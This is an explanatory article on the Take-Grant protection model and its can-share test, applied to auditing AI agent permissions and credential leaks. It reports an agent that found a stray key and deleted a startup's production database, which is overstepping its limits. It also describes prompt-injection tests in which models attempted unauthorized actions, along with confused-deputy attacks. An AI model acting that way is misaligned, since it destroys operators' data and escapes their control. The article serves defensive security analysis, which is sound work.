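# Take-Grant can-share analysis of AI agent permissions

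## Tool-using agents and the question of whether a right can leak

The Take-Grant protection model shows how permissions can spread through a computer system by representing the system as a graph, with points for people, programs and files and arrows for the rights that one holds over another. The can-share test determines whether a given party could ever gain a given right if everyone in the system cooperated. *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security* (Jones, Lipton and Snyder, 1976) presented the test, whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph. Two months earlier, three other computer scientists had published a proof that no algorithm can do the same job for permission systems in general.

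Earlier work on whether a right can leak was written with operating systems in mind. AI agents raise the question again, because companies now give programs built on language models access to mailboxes, payment services and databases, and those programs pass work and sometimes credentials to one another.

### How an agent acts, and with what permissions

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding ordinary software, called the harness, that finds requests for action in the text and carries them out. Franco and Gershenson (2026) define this cycle precisely in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. The agent starts with a context that holds only the user's input, x. In each round, the model reads the context and either stops or requests that the computer run a program q on an input i. If q finishes, the harness appends the output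 to the context, which grows from [x] to [x, o₀] to [x, o₀, o₁], and the next round begins. If q never finishes, the agent hangs.

Each such request is a tool call, and a tool can do anything software can, such as search the web, open a file or refund a customer. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, traced the cycle through the source code of LangChain, a framework for building agents. In LangChain, a parser turns the model's text into a tool name and arguments, a dispatcher looks up the name in a table, and the tool runs with those arguments. The harness makes the call using whatever credentials its operator installed, so the model never accesses the bank account directly.

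An agent's permissions are set in several places. The tool list determines which tools the model can call. A tool often uses a token or key, a string that a service accepts as proof of permission, and the token's scope limits what the tool can do at that service. File rules specify which directories the agent may read or change. Approval prompts make the harness ask a person before a risky step.

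Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets a user approve a command and choose not to be asked about it again. *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) describes an investigation by the security firm Apiiro into how these approvals can expose credentials in code repositories. Apiiro's researchers found 2,539 distinct secrets, including database passwords and API keys, in 1,994 repositories.

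Tool lists are coarse. Mellafe Zuvic audited LangChain, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three restrict which tools an agent can call, but by default none checks whether the agent may use the particular values in a call, such as the account or the amount.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), distinguishes permission from authority. A permission is one specific allowed operation, while authority is the whole range of resources a party may access and effects it may produce. An administrator can read permissions off a settings page, but authority is harder to determine because tools lead to other parties with their own permissions. In the survey's running example, an assistant prepares a report from approved records and hands the draft to a second agent for review. Delegated agents can have their own identities and credentials.

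The set of parties can also grow during a task. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, note that a single successful call may bring back a new credential, an account, a rented computer or another agent. Few frameworks put firm limits on such hand-offs. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) examined four popular frameworks and found that three shipped with no confinement and the fourth with only partial confinement, which leaves the model itself to control access.

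### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

The model is unreliable at enforcing permissions because its context mixes the user's instructions with whatever the tools return. Anyone who can place text where an agent will read it, such as in a web page, an email or a support ticket, can try to steer what the agent does next. This attack is called prompt injection, and it doesn't require the attacker to control any code.

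Mellafe Zuvic reports testing 27 models with injected instructions presented as a necessary part of the user's task. Each model's score was the share of trials in which it attempted the unauthorized action, in a sandbox that blocked any real effect. Twelve cheaper models of the sort that companies might run in bulk averaged 60%, and fifteen flagship models averaged 19%. Individual scores ranged from 100% for gpt-4o-mini to zero for gemini-3.1-pro-preview. To test what happens after an attempt, Mellafe Zuvic also fed LangChain a fixed tool call that switched a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and the default dispatcher ran it.

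Security researchers have long called a program in this position a confused deputy. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. When one user entered the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote it and destroyed the billing records.

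A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own rights on that person's behalf. Hardy argued that the compiler in his example was confused because it had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's, and could not specify which one it was using when it opened a file. An agent that refunds money because of instructions in an email has much the same problem.

Many legitimate services also use rights that their users lack. A payment gateway, for example, moves money using banking powers that the customer doesn't have. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) separates legitimate uses from abuses by whether the requester was entitled to bring about the result. The customer was entitled to cause the payment, but Tymshare's user was not entitled to cause a write to the billing file. No right was transferred at Tymshare, since the user could cause the write without acquiring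 permission to write the file.

### From today's permissions to tomorrow's

Sometimes an agent does acquire a right it wasn't granted. Suppose a company lets a coding agent read its code repository but gives it no permission on the customer database. If an engineer left a key to that database in one of the repository's files, the agent can read the key and use it to get into the database, even though the agent's settings are exactly as the company intended.

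Something close to this happened in April 2026 at a startup, PocketOS. According to Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, an agent in the coding tool Cursor was working on a routine task when it found a key in the code it was scanning. It used the key to reach the production database and deleted the database in nine seconds. Mallett (2026) gives the same time in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*.

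Computer scientists describe such situations with an access matrix, which *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) made precise enough to prove theorems about. A subject is something that can act, such as a person, a running program or an agent. An object is something that cannot act, such as a file or a database. A right is a label such as read, write or own. The matrix has a row for every subject and a column for every subject and object, and each cell lists the rights that the row's subject holds over the column's entry. Sorting things into subjects and objects takes some judgement. Bishop's *Applying the Take-Grant Protection Model* gives the example of a stretch of memory, which might be an object while idle and a subject while the computer executes it.

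With these terms the safety question is short: from today's permissions, can this party ever obtain that right?

Today's permissions alone don't show whether a right can leak. Tripunitara and Li explain in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* that checking whether a subject holds a right now means looking at one cell of the access matrix, while the safety question concerns every state the system can reach from the present one. Harrison and colleagues give an example with two processes, Sam and Joe, in a system where a file's owner may give others access to it. Sam creates a data file. Joe's row in the matrix is empty before and after, but Joe can now gain the right to read the file because Sam's row contains "own", which lets Sam grant that right. Someone who studied only Joe's row would miss this, just as someone who studied only the coding agent's settings would miss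 the key.

Agents add their own complications. Zhu and Wang point out that the same call to start a cloud computer, authorized by the same permission, can return either a machine with a narrow role, suited to reading one task's data, or one attached to a much broader service identity.

The order of actions also matters. An agent may have permission to open a confidential file and to send email, under a policy that forbids sending email after opening the file. A lemma in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) shows that a fixed list of allowed actions can't enforce this policy. A checker that sees only the list and the current action gets the same input whether or not the agent has opened the file. If it allows the email, it also allows emails sent after the file was opened, and if it refuses, it also blocks emails that the policy permits.

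Harrison and colleagues wanted the safety question to help a user who is about to give away a right find out whether it could spread to people who ought not to have it. They advised first deleting from the matrix the subjects whom the user trusts not to pass the right on, and this advice still applies. Without this step, the answer is trivially "unsafe", since an owner can always hand out access.

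### Why no general test exists

In the 1976 model, a protection system consists of a finite set of rights and a finite set of commands. A command checks whether certain rights are in certain cells of the access matrix. If they are, it performs a fixed series of steps, each of which enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. Commands have no loops or arithmetic. A right leaks when a command enters it into a cell that did not contain it. The safety question is whether a given right can leak. Harrison and colleagues proved that this question is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly for every such system and starting matrix.

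Harrison and colleagues' proof uses permissions to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that sits over one cell at a time, and a finite number of internal states. The proof represents each tape cell with a subject and makes each subject the owner of the next, forming a chain. If a cell holds the symbol X, its subject has a right named X over itself. If the head is over that cell and the machine is in state q, the subject also has a right named q over itself. Each move of the machine becomes a command that deletes and adds these rights, and when the head passes the end of the chain, a command creates a new subject there. The right that stands for the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine enters that state. No algorithm can tell, for every machine, whether this will happen, so none can tell,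 for every permission system, whether the right will leak.

Harrison and colleagues also showed that even a separate test for each system is not always possible. A universal Turing machine, which can imitate every other Turing machine, translates into one particular set of commands for which no test works on every starting matrix. The fact that real computers are finite helps little. Without commands that create subjects or objects, the question becomes decidable, but it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve in a polynomial amount of memory, which probably means exponential running time.

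Tripunitara and Li later found errors elsewhere in the paper and a small gap in this proof, which overlooks machines that begin in their final state. The gap is easy to fix, and the theorem still holds. They also proved that it is undecidable whether a named subject can gain a named right over a named object, which is the question an agent's operator would ask.

### One fixed set of rules

The theorem still allows tests that cover only some permission systems. Harrison and colleagues compared it with a result about grammars. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary context-free grammar is ambiguous, but a language designer can write a particular grammar and prove that it isn't. They hoped to find a wide, useful class of permission systems with a workable test. They called the one class they had, in which every command performs a single step, "not terribly realistic".

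Jones and colleagues wanted proofs for practical reasons. They wrote that there were many stories of attackers breaking "secure" systems within hours, and they partly blamed informal arguments, since simple protection mechanisms can interact in extremely complex ways. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, says the model was a response to the undecidability result. Harrison's theorem allows arbitrary commands, whereas Take-Grant fixes them in advance as take, grant, create and remove. Bishop credits this restriction with making the safety question answerable. It also makes the model less general, so the test does not cover any movement of permissions that these four rules cannot express.

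Undecidability results about agents are easy to confuse with the one from 1976. Franco and Gershenson imagine an agent that runs some program and, if the program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent will do harm means predicting whether the first program finishes, which is the halting problem. *SoK* (2025) uses a similar construction to show that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary agent will stay within a fixed set of permissions. Both results concern what an agent will do. Can-share analysis determines which rights the agent could acquire if it and every other subject cooperated fully, so it doesn't require predicting the model's behaviour.

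This makes the test look well suited to agents, whose behaviour is the hardest part to pin down, but no published study appears to have run can-share on an agent deployment. Zhu and Wang cite the 1976 theorem as a reason to confine their own system to cases it can decide. Two questions remain open. The first is whether the test applies to agents at all, since their permissions consist of tool lists, tokens and approval prompts, and nobody has labelled any of these "take" or "grant". The second is how informative each answer is, since a "yes" may depend on cooperation that never happens and a "no" covers only the routes that someone thought to include in the graph.

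## The four Take-Grant rules and the can-share test

Take-Grant analysis works on a protection graph, whose vertices are subjects and objects. The label on an edge from x to y lists the rights x holds over y. Objects can hold rights too, much as a directory can hold rights over the files in it, but they can't use them.

The take (t) and grant (g) rights let a subject transfer other rights. All remaining rights, such as read (r) and write (w), are inert, meaning a subject cannot use them to transfer rights.

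### The rules

Snyder defines four rules for changing the graph. In each rule, x must be a subject, the named vertices must be distinct, and α stands for any right or set of rights on the relevant edge.

| Rule | What must already hold | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take | x holds t over y, and y holds α over z | x also holds α over z | A manager with take over a clerk takes the clerk's right to read a ledger |
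| Grant | x holds g over y, and x holds α over z | y also holds α over z | A manager with grant over a clerk gives the clerk the manager's own right to read a ledger |
| Create | Nothing | A new subject or object n appears, and x holds whatever rights it chooses over n | A clerk creates a file with read and write over it |
| Remove | x holds α over y | x no longer holds α over y | A clerk gives up the right to write to a ledger |

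Take and grant copy rights, so the vertex that had the right keeps it. Both need only x to act, so the clerk in the first example doesn't have to agree or even be running. Create gives x rights over the new vertex, which starts with no rights of its own.

A lecture in UC Davis' *ECS 235B, Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026) shows how to combine the rules to set up a shared buffer. A trusted process s holds the grant right over two other processes, p and q. It creates a buffer b with read and write rights over it, then grants both rights to p and then to q. After these three steps, p and q can communicate through b.

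### Sending rights the wrong way along an edge

Two short lemmas prove that a take or grant edge can carry rights in both directions if both ends are subjects and they cooperate. This is not obvious, because a take edge seems to carry rights only from the vertex it points at to the vertex that holds it, and a grant edge seems to carry them only the other way.

For the take edge, suppose that subject a holds t over subject b, and that a also holds α over some vertex z. The edge lets a take from b. The lemma states that b can nonetheless gain α over z:

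1. b creates a new object n, with t and g over it.
2. a takes (g to n) from b, which the take rule allows because a holds t over b and b holds g over n.
3. a grants (α to z) to n, using the grant right it has just acquired.
4. b takes (α to z) from n, using the take right it has had over n since the first step.

For the grant edge, suppose that a holds g over b, and that b holds α over z. The edge lets a give rights to b. To bring b's right back to a, the two subjects again use a new object:

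1. a creates a new object n, with t and g over it.
2. a grants (g to n) to b.
3. b grants (α to z) to n.
4. a takes (α to z) from n.

In both proofs n serves as a drop box, where one party can put rights and the other can take them out. Bishop and Snyder (1979), in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, use the grant case to show why the model needs the create rule, without which a could never get the right in their example. The proofs also require that both a and b can act. If b were an object, it could not create n for the first lemma or put anything into n for the second.

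The lemmas imply that Take-Grant cannot enforce a one-way flow of rights between subjects, such as from a supervisor to its workers. If rights can move from p to q by any route, the rules also allow them to move from q to p. Lockman and Minsky (1982) called this a "puzzling and unfortunate limitation" in *Unidirectional Transport of Rights and Take–Grant Control*.

### Islands, spans and bridges

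A graph containing only subjects is easy to analyse because the direction of take and grant edges between subjects doesn't matter. *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) covers this case. In such a graph, x can gain α over y exactly when some vertex already holds α over y and a chain of take and grant edges, pointing in any direction, joins that vertex to x.

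Most graphs also contain objects, which break the chain in some places but not in others. The general test therefore first groups the subjects into islands. An island is a maximal set of subjects connected by take or grant edges, with no objects in between. A subject with no take or grant edge to another subject is an island by itself. By the lemmas, any right one member of an island holds can reach every other member.

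The remaining definitions concern paths that may run through objects. The symbol t→ denotes a take edge that points forward along the path, and t← denotes one that points back. Likewise, g→ and g← denote forward and backward grant edges.

A terminal span runs from a subject to another vertex along t→ edges only. The subject can acquire any right that the vertex at the end of the span holds. Suppose subject a holds t over m₁, m₁ holds t over m₂, and m₂ holds r over a file. Then a takes (t to m₂) from m₁ and uses it to take (r to the file) from m₂. Longer spans work the same way.

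An initial span also starts at a subject and follows zero or more t→ edges, but it ends with a single g→ edge. The subject can use repeated takes to get the grant right over the last vertex, then grant that vertex any right it holds. For convenience, the definitions also count a path of length zero as a span of either kind.

A bridge is a path between two subjects over which rights can pass even though the subjects aren't neighbours. Snyder requires every vertex between the two ends to be an object, and allows only four forms. In the two forms that include a grant edge, the repeated take edges can occur zero times.

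| Form of the path from a to b | Example with one object m in between |
|---|---|
| t→ repeated | a holds t over m, and m holds t over b |
| t← repeated | b holds t over m, and m holds t over a |
| t→ repeated, then g→, then t← repeated | a holds g over m, and b holds t over m |
| t→ repeated, then g←, then t← repeated | a holds t over m, and b holds g over m |

If every edge on the path is a take edge pointing the same way, the subject at the tail end can acquire t over each vertex in turn until it holds t over the subject at the other end. A take edge then joins the two subjects directly, so rights can pass both ways between them by the lemma for take edges.

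The forms with a grant edge use the object in the middle as a drop box. After the preliminary takes, one subject, the depositor, holds g over some object m, and the other, the collector, holds t over m. The depositor can send a right to the collector by granting it to m, and the collector can then take it from m.

Passing a right back from the collector to the depositor takes more steps, because the collector can't grant anything to m. The depositor creates an object n with t and g over it and grants (g to n) to m. The collector takes (g to n) from m and grants the right to n. The depositor then takes the right from n. *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System* (Bishop, 1988) gives the same construction but misprints the last step as a second grant by the collector.

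### The theorem

The predicate can-share(α, x, y, G₀) is true if some finite sequence of the four rules turns the graph G₀ into one where x holds α over y. Such a sequence is called a witness. The definition alone gives no way to compute the answer, since there are infinitely many sequences to try. The theorem replaces the definition with conditions on G₀ that a program can check.

Can-share(α, x, y, G₀) is true if and only if x already holds α over y in G₀, or all of these conditions hold:

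- Source: some vertex s holds α over y in G₀.
- Collection: there is a subject s′ that either is s or has a terminal span to s.
- Delivery: there is a subject x′ that either is x or has an initial span to x.
- Connection: there is a sequence of islands, the first containing x′ and the last containing s′, with a bridge between each island and the next. The sequence may consist of a single island.

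Here α is a single right. Checking whether x can gain several rights over y requires a separate test for each, since the rights may come from different sources.

Bishop and Snyder illustrate the theorem with a graph of nine vertices. With new labels, it has subjects x, a, b, c and s′, and these edges:

- a holds g over x.
- a holds t over the object m₁, which holds g over b.
- c holds t over the object m₂, which also holds g over b.
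- s′ holds g over c and t over the vertex s.
- s holds r over y.

Can x ever read y? The vertex s is the source, and s′ can collect from it by a terminal span of one edge. No delivery is needed, because x is a subject and can serve as its own x′. The islands are {x, a}, {b} and {c, s′}. The path from a through m₁ to b reads t→ g→, and the path from b through m₂ to c reads g← t←, so both are bridges. All the conditions hold, and x can gain the right in seven steps:

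1. s′ takes (r to y) from s.
2. s′ grants (r to y) to c.
3. c takes (g to b) from m₂.
4. c grants (r to y) to b.
5. a takes (g to b) from m₁.
6. a grants (g to x) to b.
7. b grants (r to y) to x.

The subject x holds no rights in the original graph, and the other four subjects perform every step.

The same sequence shows why the conditions are always sufficient. First, s′ takes α over y along the terminal span. The right then spreads through the last island, across a bridge to a neighboring island, and so on until it reaches x′. If x is an object, x′ uses its initial span to grant the right to x. Each step follows from the earlier definitions and lemmas.

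Each condition is also necessary. The source is needed because take and grant only copy a right that some vertex already holds over y, and create adds edges only to a new vertex. So if nobody can delete a file today, nobody will ever gain the right to delete it, even if everyone cooperates.

Collection matters when s is an object. An object can't give its right away, so a subject with t over s must take it. If no subject has t over s yet, one must take that right from an object that has it, and so on back along a chain of take edges called a terminal span. Delivery matters when x is an object, because a subject must then hold g over x to grant it the right. The same reasoning leads back along a chain that ends in a grant edge, called an initial span.

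The connection condition is harder to prove. Bishop's 1988 report proves it by induction on the length of the witness. Suppose that in the last step x takes α over y from a vertex z. Just before that step, x held t over z, and z held α over y. Each of those facts has a shorter witness, so the theorem applies to both by the induction hypothesis.

Applying the theorem to x's take right gives a subject u that is joined to x by islands and bridges and reaches z by take edges alone. Applying it to z's right over y gives a subject v that is joined to the source by islands and bridges and either can grant to z or is z itself. If z is an object, the path from u to v through z is t→ repeated, then g←, then t← repeated, which is one of the permitted forms. If z is a subject, the path from u to z consists only of takes, which is another permitted form. A similar argument covers witnesses that end with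 a grant. The four forms therefore cover every way in which one subject's reach can usefully meet another's.

The can-share test assumes that every subject will cooperate to transfer the right. The later tests for theft and for the number of conspirators relax this assumption.

### Running the test

A program can check the conditions with one search from x towards the source. The program first finds the islands by discarding the objects, ignoring the inert rights and the direction of edges, and grouping the subjects that remain connected.

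The search then spreads breadth-first from x. For each vertex it reaches, it must also record how far along a permitted path it is, because the same object may be useful in one part of a path and useless in another. Objects need only two labels. "Outbound" means that the search has followed only t→ edges since it left a subject, and "inbound" means that only t← edges may follow.

| Current position | Edges the search may follow | Label of an object reached this way |
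|---|---|---|
| A subject | t→ | Outbound |
| A subject | t←, g→ or g← | Inbound |
| An outbound object | t→ | Outbound |
| An outbound object | g→ or g← | Inbound |
| An inbound object | t← | Inbound |

If a permitted edge leads to a subject, the search has completed a bridge or moved within an island. It adds that subject's whole island to its list and continues from each member. If x is an object, the search first follows a grant edge backward from x and labels any object it finds there as inbound.

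The answer is "yes" as soon as the search reaches a subject or an outbound object that holds α over y. Reaching an inbound object that holds α isn't enough, because the path to it is not a terminal span, so no subject can take from it along that path. If the search runs out of edges first, the answer is "no", unless x already held the right.

In the nine-vertex example, the search starts with the island {x, a}. It goes from a to m₁, which it labels outbound, and follows the grant edge to b. From b it goes backward along a grant edge to m₂, which it labels inbound, and then backward along a take edge to c. Reaching c brings in s′, and a take edge leads from s′ to the object s, which the search labels outbound. Since s holds r over y, the program reports "yes".

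The running time is linear in V + E, the number of vertices plus the number of edges. Grouping subjects into islands takes one pass through the graph. The search then visits each subject once and each object at most twice, once under each label, so it examines each edge a small, fixed number of times.

*Analysis of access in the Take-Grant model* (2012) describes a much slower method. It finds islands with Floyd's algorithm, which computes shortest paths between all pairs of vertices, and uses separate procedures to look for bridges and spans. The paper gives a bound of N⁴ steps for N vertices. On a graph with 1,000 vertices and 5,000 edges, that bound is a trillion, while V + E is 6,000. The test depends only on whether a suitable path exists, so most of the information about shortest paths is unused.

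The same search can also find every right that x could ever have over anything in the original graph. The route from x to a source doesn't depend on which right the source holds, so if the program continues after the first success, it finds every vertex from which x could obtain rights. It then combines the rights those vertices hold with x's own.

### Why unlimited creation is harmless

Any subject can create new vertices at any time, and a witness can contain any number of create steps. Harrison and colleagues used creation to simulate a Turing machine's unbounded tape in their undecidability proof. The can-share search, however, examines only the vertices of the original graph.

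Bishop and Snyder's argument for ignoring the new vertices begins by rearranging the witness. They drop the remove steps, because an extra edge never prevents anyone from gaining a right. They then move all the create steps to the front, because creating a vertex doesn't depend on any earlier take or grant. A subject may create another subject, which creates a third, and so on, but before any take or grant step, each such family connects to the original graph through exactly one original subject. They call this subject the "father" of the vertices in the family.

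A family of new vertices therefore can't connect two previously separate parts of the graph. A path from the original graph must enter and leave the family through the same father. Any proof of sharing that relies on a created vertex can use the father instead. New vertices are useful as drop boxes, as in the lemmas, but the definitions of island and bridge already allow for that.

The linear-time result depends on what the Take-Grant rules can do. It doesn't follow from the earlier theorem by Harrison and colleagues, which showed that the safety question is decidable when every command performs a single step. The create rule performs two steps, adding a vertex and giving its creator rights over it. Bishop's 1988 report wrongly attributes the tractability of Take-Grant to single-step rules, but Bishop's later report, *Applying the Take-Grant Protection Model*, correctly describes the rules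 as falling outside that class.

### A shared store that passes nothing

The exact form of a bridge matters most in cases that look dangerous but aren't. To apply the definitions, suppose that agents A and B both hold take over an object M that serves as a store, and that A can read a file F but B can't. M is empty and nobody holds grant over it, so nobody can put a right there for B to take, and B can't gain the right to read F.

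Agents A and B each have a take edge to M, so the path from A to B reads t→ t←. None of the four forms allows this, because a forward take edge can be followed by a backward one only if a grant edge comes between them. Snyder calls such a path a "false bridge". A search from A reaches M and labels it outbound, but may not then follow B's take edge backwards. The search from B, which this question requires, fails for the same reason, so the answer is "no".

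This follows directly from the rules. No rule gives anyone a right over an existing vertex unless somebody already holds that right over it. Both agents can take from M, but nobody holds grant over it, so nobody ever will, and M will stay empty. Nobody holds take or grant over A or B either, so no one can take rights from A or grant them to B. B can therefore take only from M and from whatever it creates, and the right to read F can't get into any of them. A could create a drop box, but it couldn't give B access to it. If A has an ordinary write right over M, B still can't get the right to read F, because write is inert. Text that A writes to M may still reach B, but the information-flow rules cover that.

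*Applying the Take-Grant Protection Model* states the theorem correctly, but its simpler version, Lemma 7, gives the wrong result in this case. Bishop replaces islands and bridges with a sequence of subjects, each connected to the next by a path of take and grant edges. As printed, the lemma places no restriction on the form of the path, so the path from A through M to B qualifies and the answer is "yes". The proof wrongly treats any such path through objects as a bridge. The corresponding theorem in the 1988 report includes the missing restriction. A program based on the printed lemma would raise false alarms wherever two agents can take from the same store.

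A different detail of wording can cause the opposite error. Suppose that M is not empty but holds both take and grant over a second store, M′. A and B still have nothing in common except M, and nobody can deposit anything in it. Now the right can pass:

1. A takes (g to M′) from M.
2. A grants (r to F) to M′.
3. B takes (t to M′) from M.
4. B takes (r to F) from M′.

The path behind this witness runs from A to M, to M′, back to M, and then to B. Its edge labels are t→ g→ t← t←, which form a bridge, but it visits M twice. Snyder's definition of a path allows this. The 1988 and 1990 reports and the UC Davis lecture all require a path's vertices to be distinct, so someone who applied that requirement literally would miss the leak. Snyder also warns that looking for ordinary paths isn't enough, and gives a graph in which the only ordinary path between the two ends fails the test although the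 right can still move. The search described above handles M′ correctly because it can visit M once as an outbound object and again as an inbound one. If it marked each object as finished after one visit, it would miss the leak too.

The answer would also reverse if B held grant instead of take over the empty M. The path would then be t→ g←, which is a bridge, so rights could pass in both directions and B could obtain A's right to read F through a new drop box.

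The answer also changes if M is a subject, such as a running service that manages the store. A, M and B then form one island, even though A and B still hold only take over M. M can create a drop box n with take and grant over it. A takes (g to n) from M and grants (r to F) to n. B takes (t to n) from M and uses it to take (r to F) from n. The original edges are the same in both cases, so whether B can gain access to F depends on whether the analyst models M as a subject or an object.

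## Turning an agent system's permissions into a Take-Grant graph

Before running can-share on an agent system, an auditor must decide which edge represents each permission. The translation below applies the model's definitions and is not a published finding.

Researchers already draw graphs of agent systems, often to track what agents do. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes a graph that gains an edge when a user instructs an agent, an agent calls a tool, or a database returns information to an agent. The system clears the graph after each round. A protection graph must also cover steps that nobody has taken yet, so an auditor draws it from settings, stored files and token scopes.

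### Which edge each permission becomes

An auditor can classify a permission by asking what changes when its holder uses it. If the holder gains rights that the target has, the permission is a take edge. If the target gains rights that the holder has, it is a grant edge. If using the permission creates a new agent or credential, the create rule applies. If nobody's rights change, the permission is inert.

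| Permission in the agent system | How to draw it |
|---|---|
| Read a place that contains a usable credential, such as a file or mailbox | t over that place, which holds the credential's rights |
| Assume another identity's role | t over the role |
| Use a group's permissions as a member | t over the group |
| Add a tool connection or token to another agent's configuration | g over that agent |
| Add members to a group | t over the group, and g over each account that can join |
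| Write a credential where another party can read it | g over that place |
| Edit a program that runs with other rights | t and g over the program |
| Start a sub-agent | Create, with t and g over the sub-agent |
| Mint a key | Create, with t and g over the key |
| Ask a service to act with credentials that it keeps to itself | An inert right, "call", over the service |
| Read or write ordinary data | r or w |

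In cloud services, a role is a named set of permissions that a program can adopt. The auditor draws the role as an object that holds those permissions, with a take (t) edge to it from every agent that may assume it. Groups work the same way. A group's manager can usually join the group, so the manager holds t over it. The manager adds an account by granting that account t over the group.

An auditor can make inert rights as specific as they like. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) represents a tool permission as a tuple of the tool, the permitted parameters, the kind of operation, an expiry time and the issuer's signature. Most of this fits in a label such as "refund up to $50" on the edge from an agent to a payment service, but the expiry time doesn't, because the basic model doesn't represent time.

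The create rule alone can miss access that a child agent gets from its role. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) proposes a formal model of sub-agents in which an agent with the "spawn" capability can start a child, and the child's role determines which tools and services it may use. A new Take-Grant vertex starts with no rights, so a parent can give its child only rights that the parent already has or can obtain. If an agent can start a child in a role with more access than its own, the auditor should draw the role as an object and give the parent t over it.

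When an agent creates a key with some of its own permissions, the graph represents this as creating an object and granting it those permissions. But some services might let the agent create a key that covers the whole account, including permissions the agent didn't have. In that case, the graph also needs a take edge from the agent to the account.

A grant edge can greatly overstate what someone is able to share. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, observe that every access-list system they know of has an "owner" or similar attribute, which lets its holder edit the list of who may use a resource. In an office system, the owner of a document can often share it with any colleague. If the auditor draws a grant edge from that owner to every colleague, all the people and agents in the company become one island. In the graph, every right that any of them holds can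 then reach all the others, although the owner could actually share only one document.

The auditor can avoid this by leaving out the grant edges and giving every colleague the right to read the document from the start, as if the owner had already shared it. This can't hide a leak, because extra rights never block a Take-Grant step, and it affects only that document. But the graph no longer shows that the owner must act, so the auditor needs a different graph to count conspirators.

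### Why reading a credential counts as taking

Most of the translation is routine. The hard part is that agents usually prove their permissions with bearer credentials, which are just text. The argument for treating read access to such a credential as take has three premises:

1. A service that accepts a bearer credential gives access to whoever presents it. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, cite the internet standard for bearer tokens, RFC 6750, which warns of exactly this.
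2. The credential is a string of characters, so anyone who reads it has a complete, working copy.
3. The agent can send the string to the service, or to another party that can.

Under these premises, an agent that reads a credential can gain every right the credential confers. The original credential still works afterward, just as the take rule leaves the source's rights in place.

Consider again the coding agent that could read a repository but had no permission on the customer database. Let the repository be an object P, which holds r and w over the database D because it contains a key. If the auditor labels the agent's edge to P as r, and nothing else in the graph leads to D, can-share is false. If the label is t, that edge is a terminal span from the agent to P, so can-share is true for both r and w, and the agent can read and change the database.

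Agents can read keys in many places. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that an audit of a fleet of healthcare agents found credentials in shell start-up files, in configuration files that any user of the machine could read, and in the agents' own workspaces. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), many frameworks guide developers to keep API keys in unencrypted environment variables. It also lists session tokens and emailed one-time passwords as credentials that agents encounter. If a one-time password is enough to sign in to an account, an agent that can read the mailbox can take the account's rights.

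Such a mailbox complicates a distinction that *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends. The paper keeps one graph of who holds authority and who passed it on, and another of where content came from and where it can flow. Tools and services appear in both graphs, as targets of authorization and as sources of untrusted text. Bearer credentials connect the two graphs more directly, because anyone who receives a token as content also gains its authority, even if nobody decided to delegate it.

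Tokens that an agent can see also change how write permissions are modeled. In the shared-store example, B couldn't obtain A's right to read the file F even if A could write to the store M, but only because write was inert. If A opens F with a token that A can see, A can copy the token into M, and B can read it there. A's write permission therefore becomes g over M, and the path from A to B becomes g→ t←. This path is a bridge, so B can now obtain the right to read F.

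This edge can still overstate the danger, because the harness may open F with a key that A never sees, which leaves A nothing to copy. Under the grant rule, A could still deposit any right it holds. To avoid a false alarm, the auditor can draw the harness as a separate vertex that holds the right over F, and give A only a right to call the harness.

A rule against passing permissions on does not justify removing an edge from the graph. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues point out in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* that people easily get around such rules by sharing the secret or by making requests on someone else's behalf. They expect agents to share credentials more readily than people do, partly because the threat of punishment means little to an agent. Of the two workarounds, only sharing the secret transfers a right.

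The premises don't always hold. Reading a file gives the agent nothing usable if the file contains only an expired token, an encrypted token or the name of a key stored elsewhere. A failure of the third premise is a weaker reason to drop the edge, because an agent with no network access can't use a database key itself but may be able to leave it where another agent will find it.

### Credentials that agents cannot copy

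The original Take-Grant papers were about capabilities, a kind of permission that the system itself stores and protects. A program can use a capability and sometimes pass it on, but can't create one by writing down the right characters. CHERI, a processor design, enforces this in hardware. *Capstone* (2023) explains that software on CHERI can make new capabilities only from existing ones, and the new ones never give more access than the capabilities the software already holds.

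Miller and colleagues describe how a program passes on a capability in most such systems. For Alice to give Bob access to Carol, she must have access to both, because messages travel only along capabilities. These are close to the conditions of the grant rule. If Alice has no access to Bob, and nothing she can reach leads to him, she can't pass him anything. A bearer token, by contrast, can be passed through any channel that carries text from Alice to Bob, such as a shared document, a log file or an email.

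Zhou and Zhang describe signed tokens that let an agent delegate part of its permissions and prevent later recipients from widening them. This narrowing, called attenuation, limits what a leaked token can do. But a signed, narrowed token still works for anyone who copies it, unless the service also checks who is presenting it. The auditor should draw the token as an object with fewer rights and keep the take edges that run to it from everyone who can read it.

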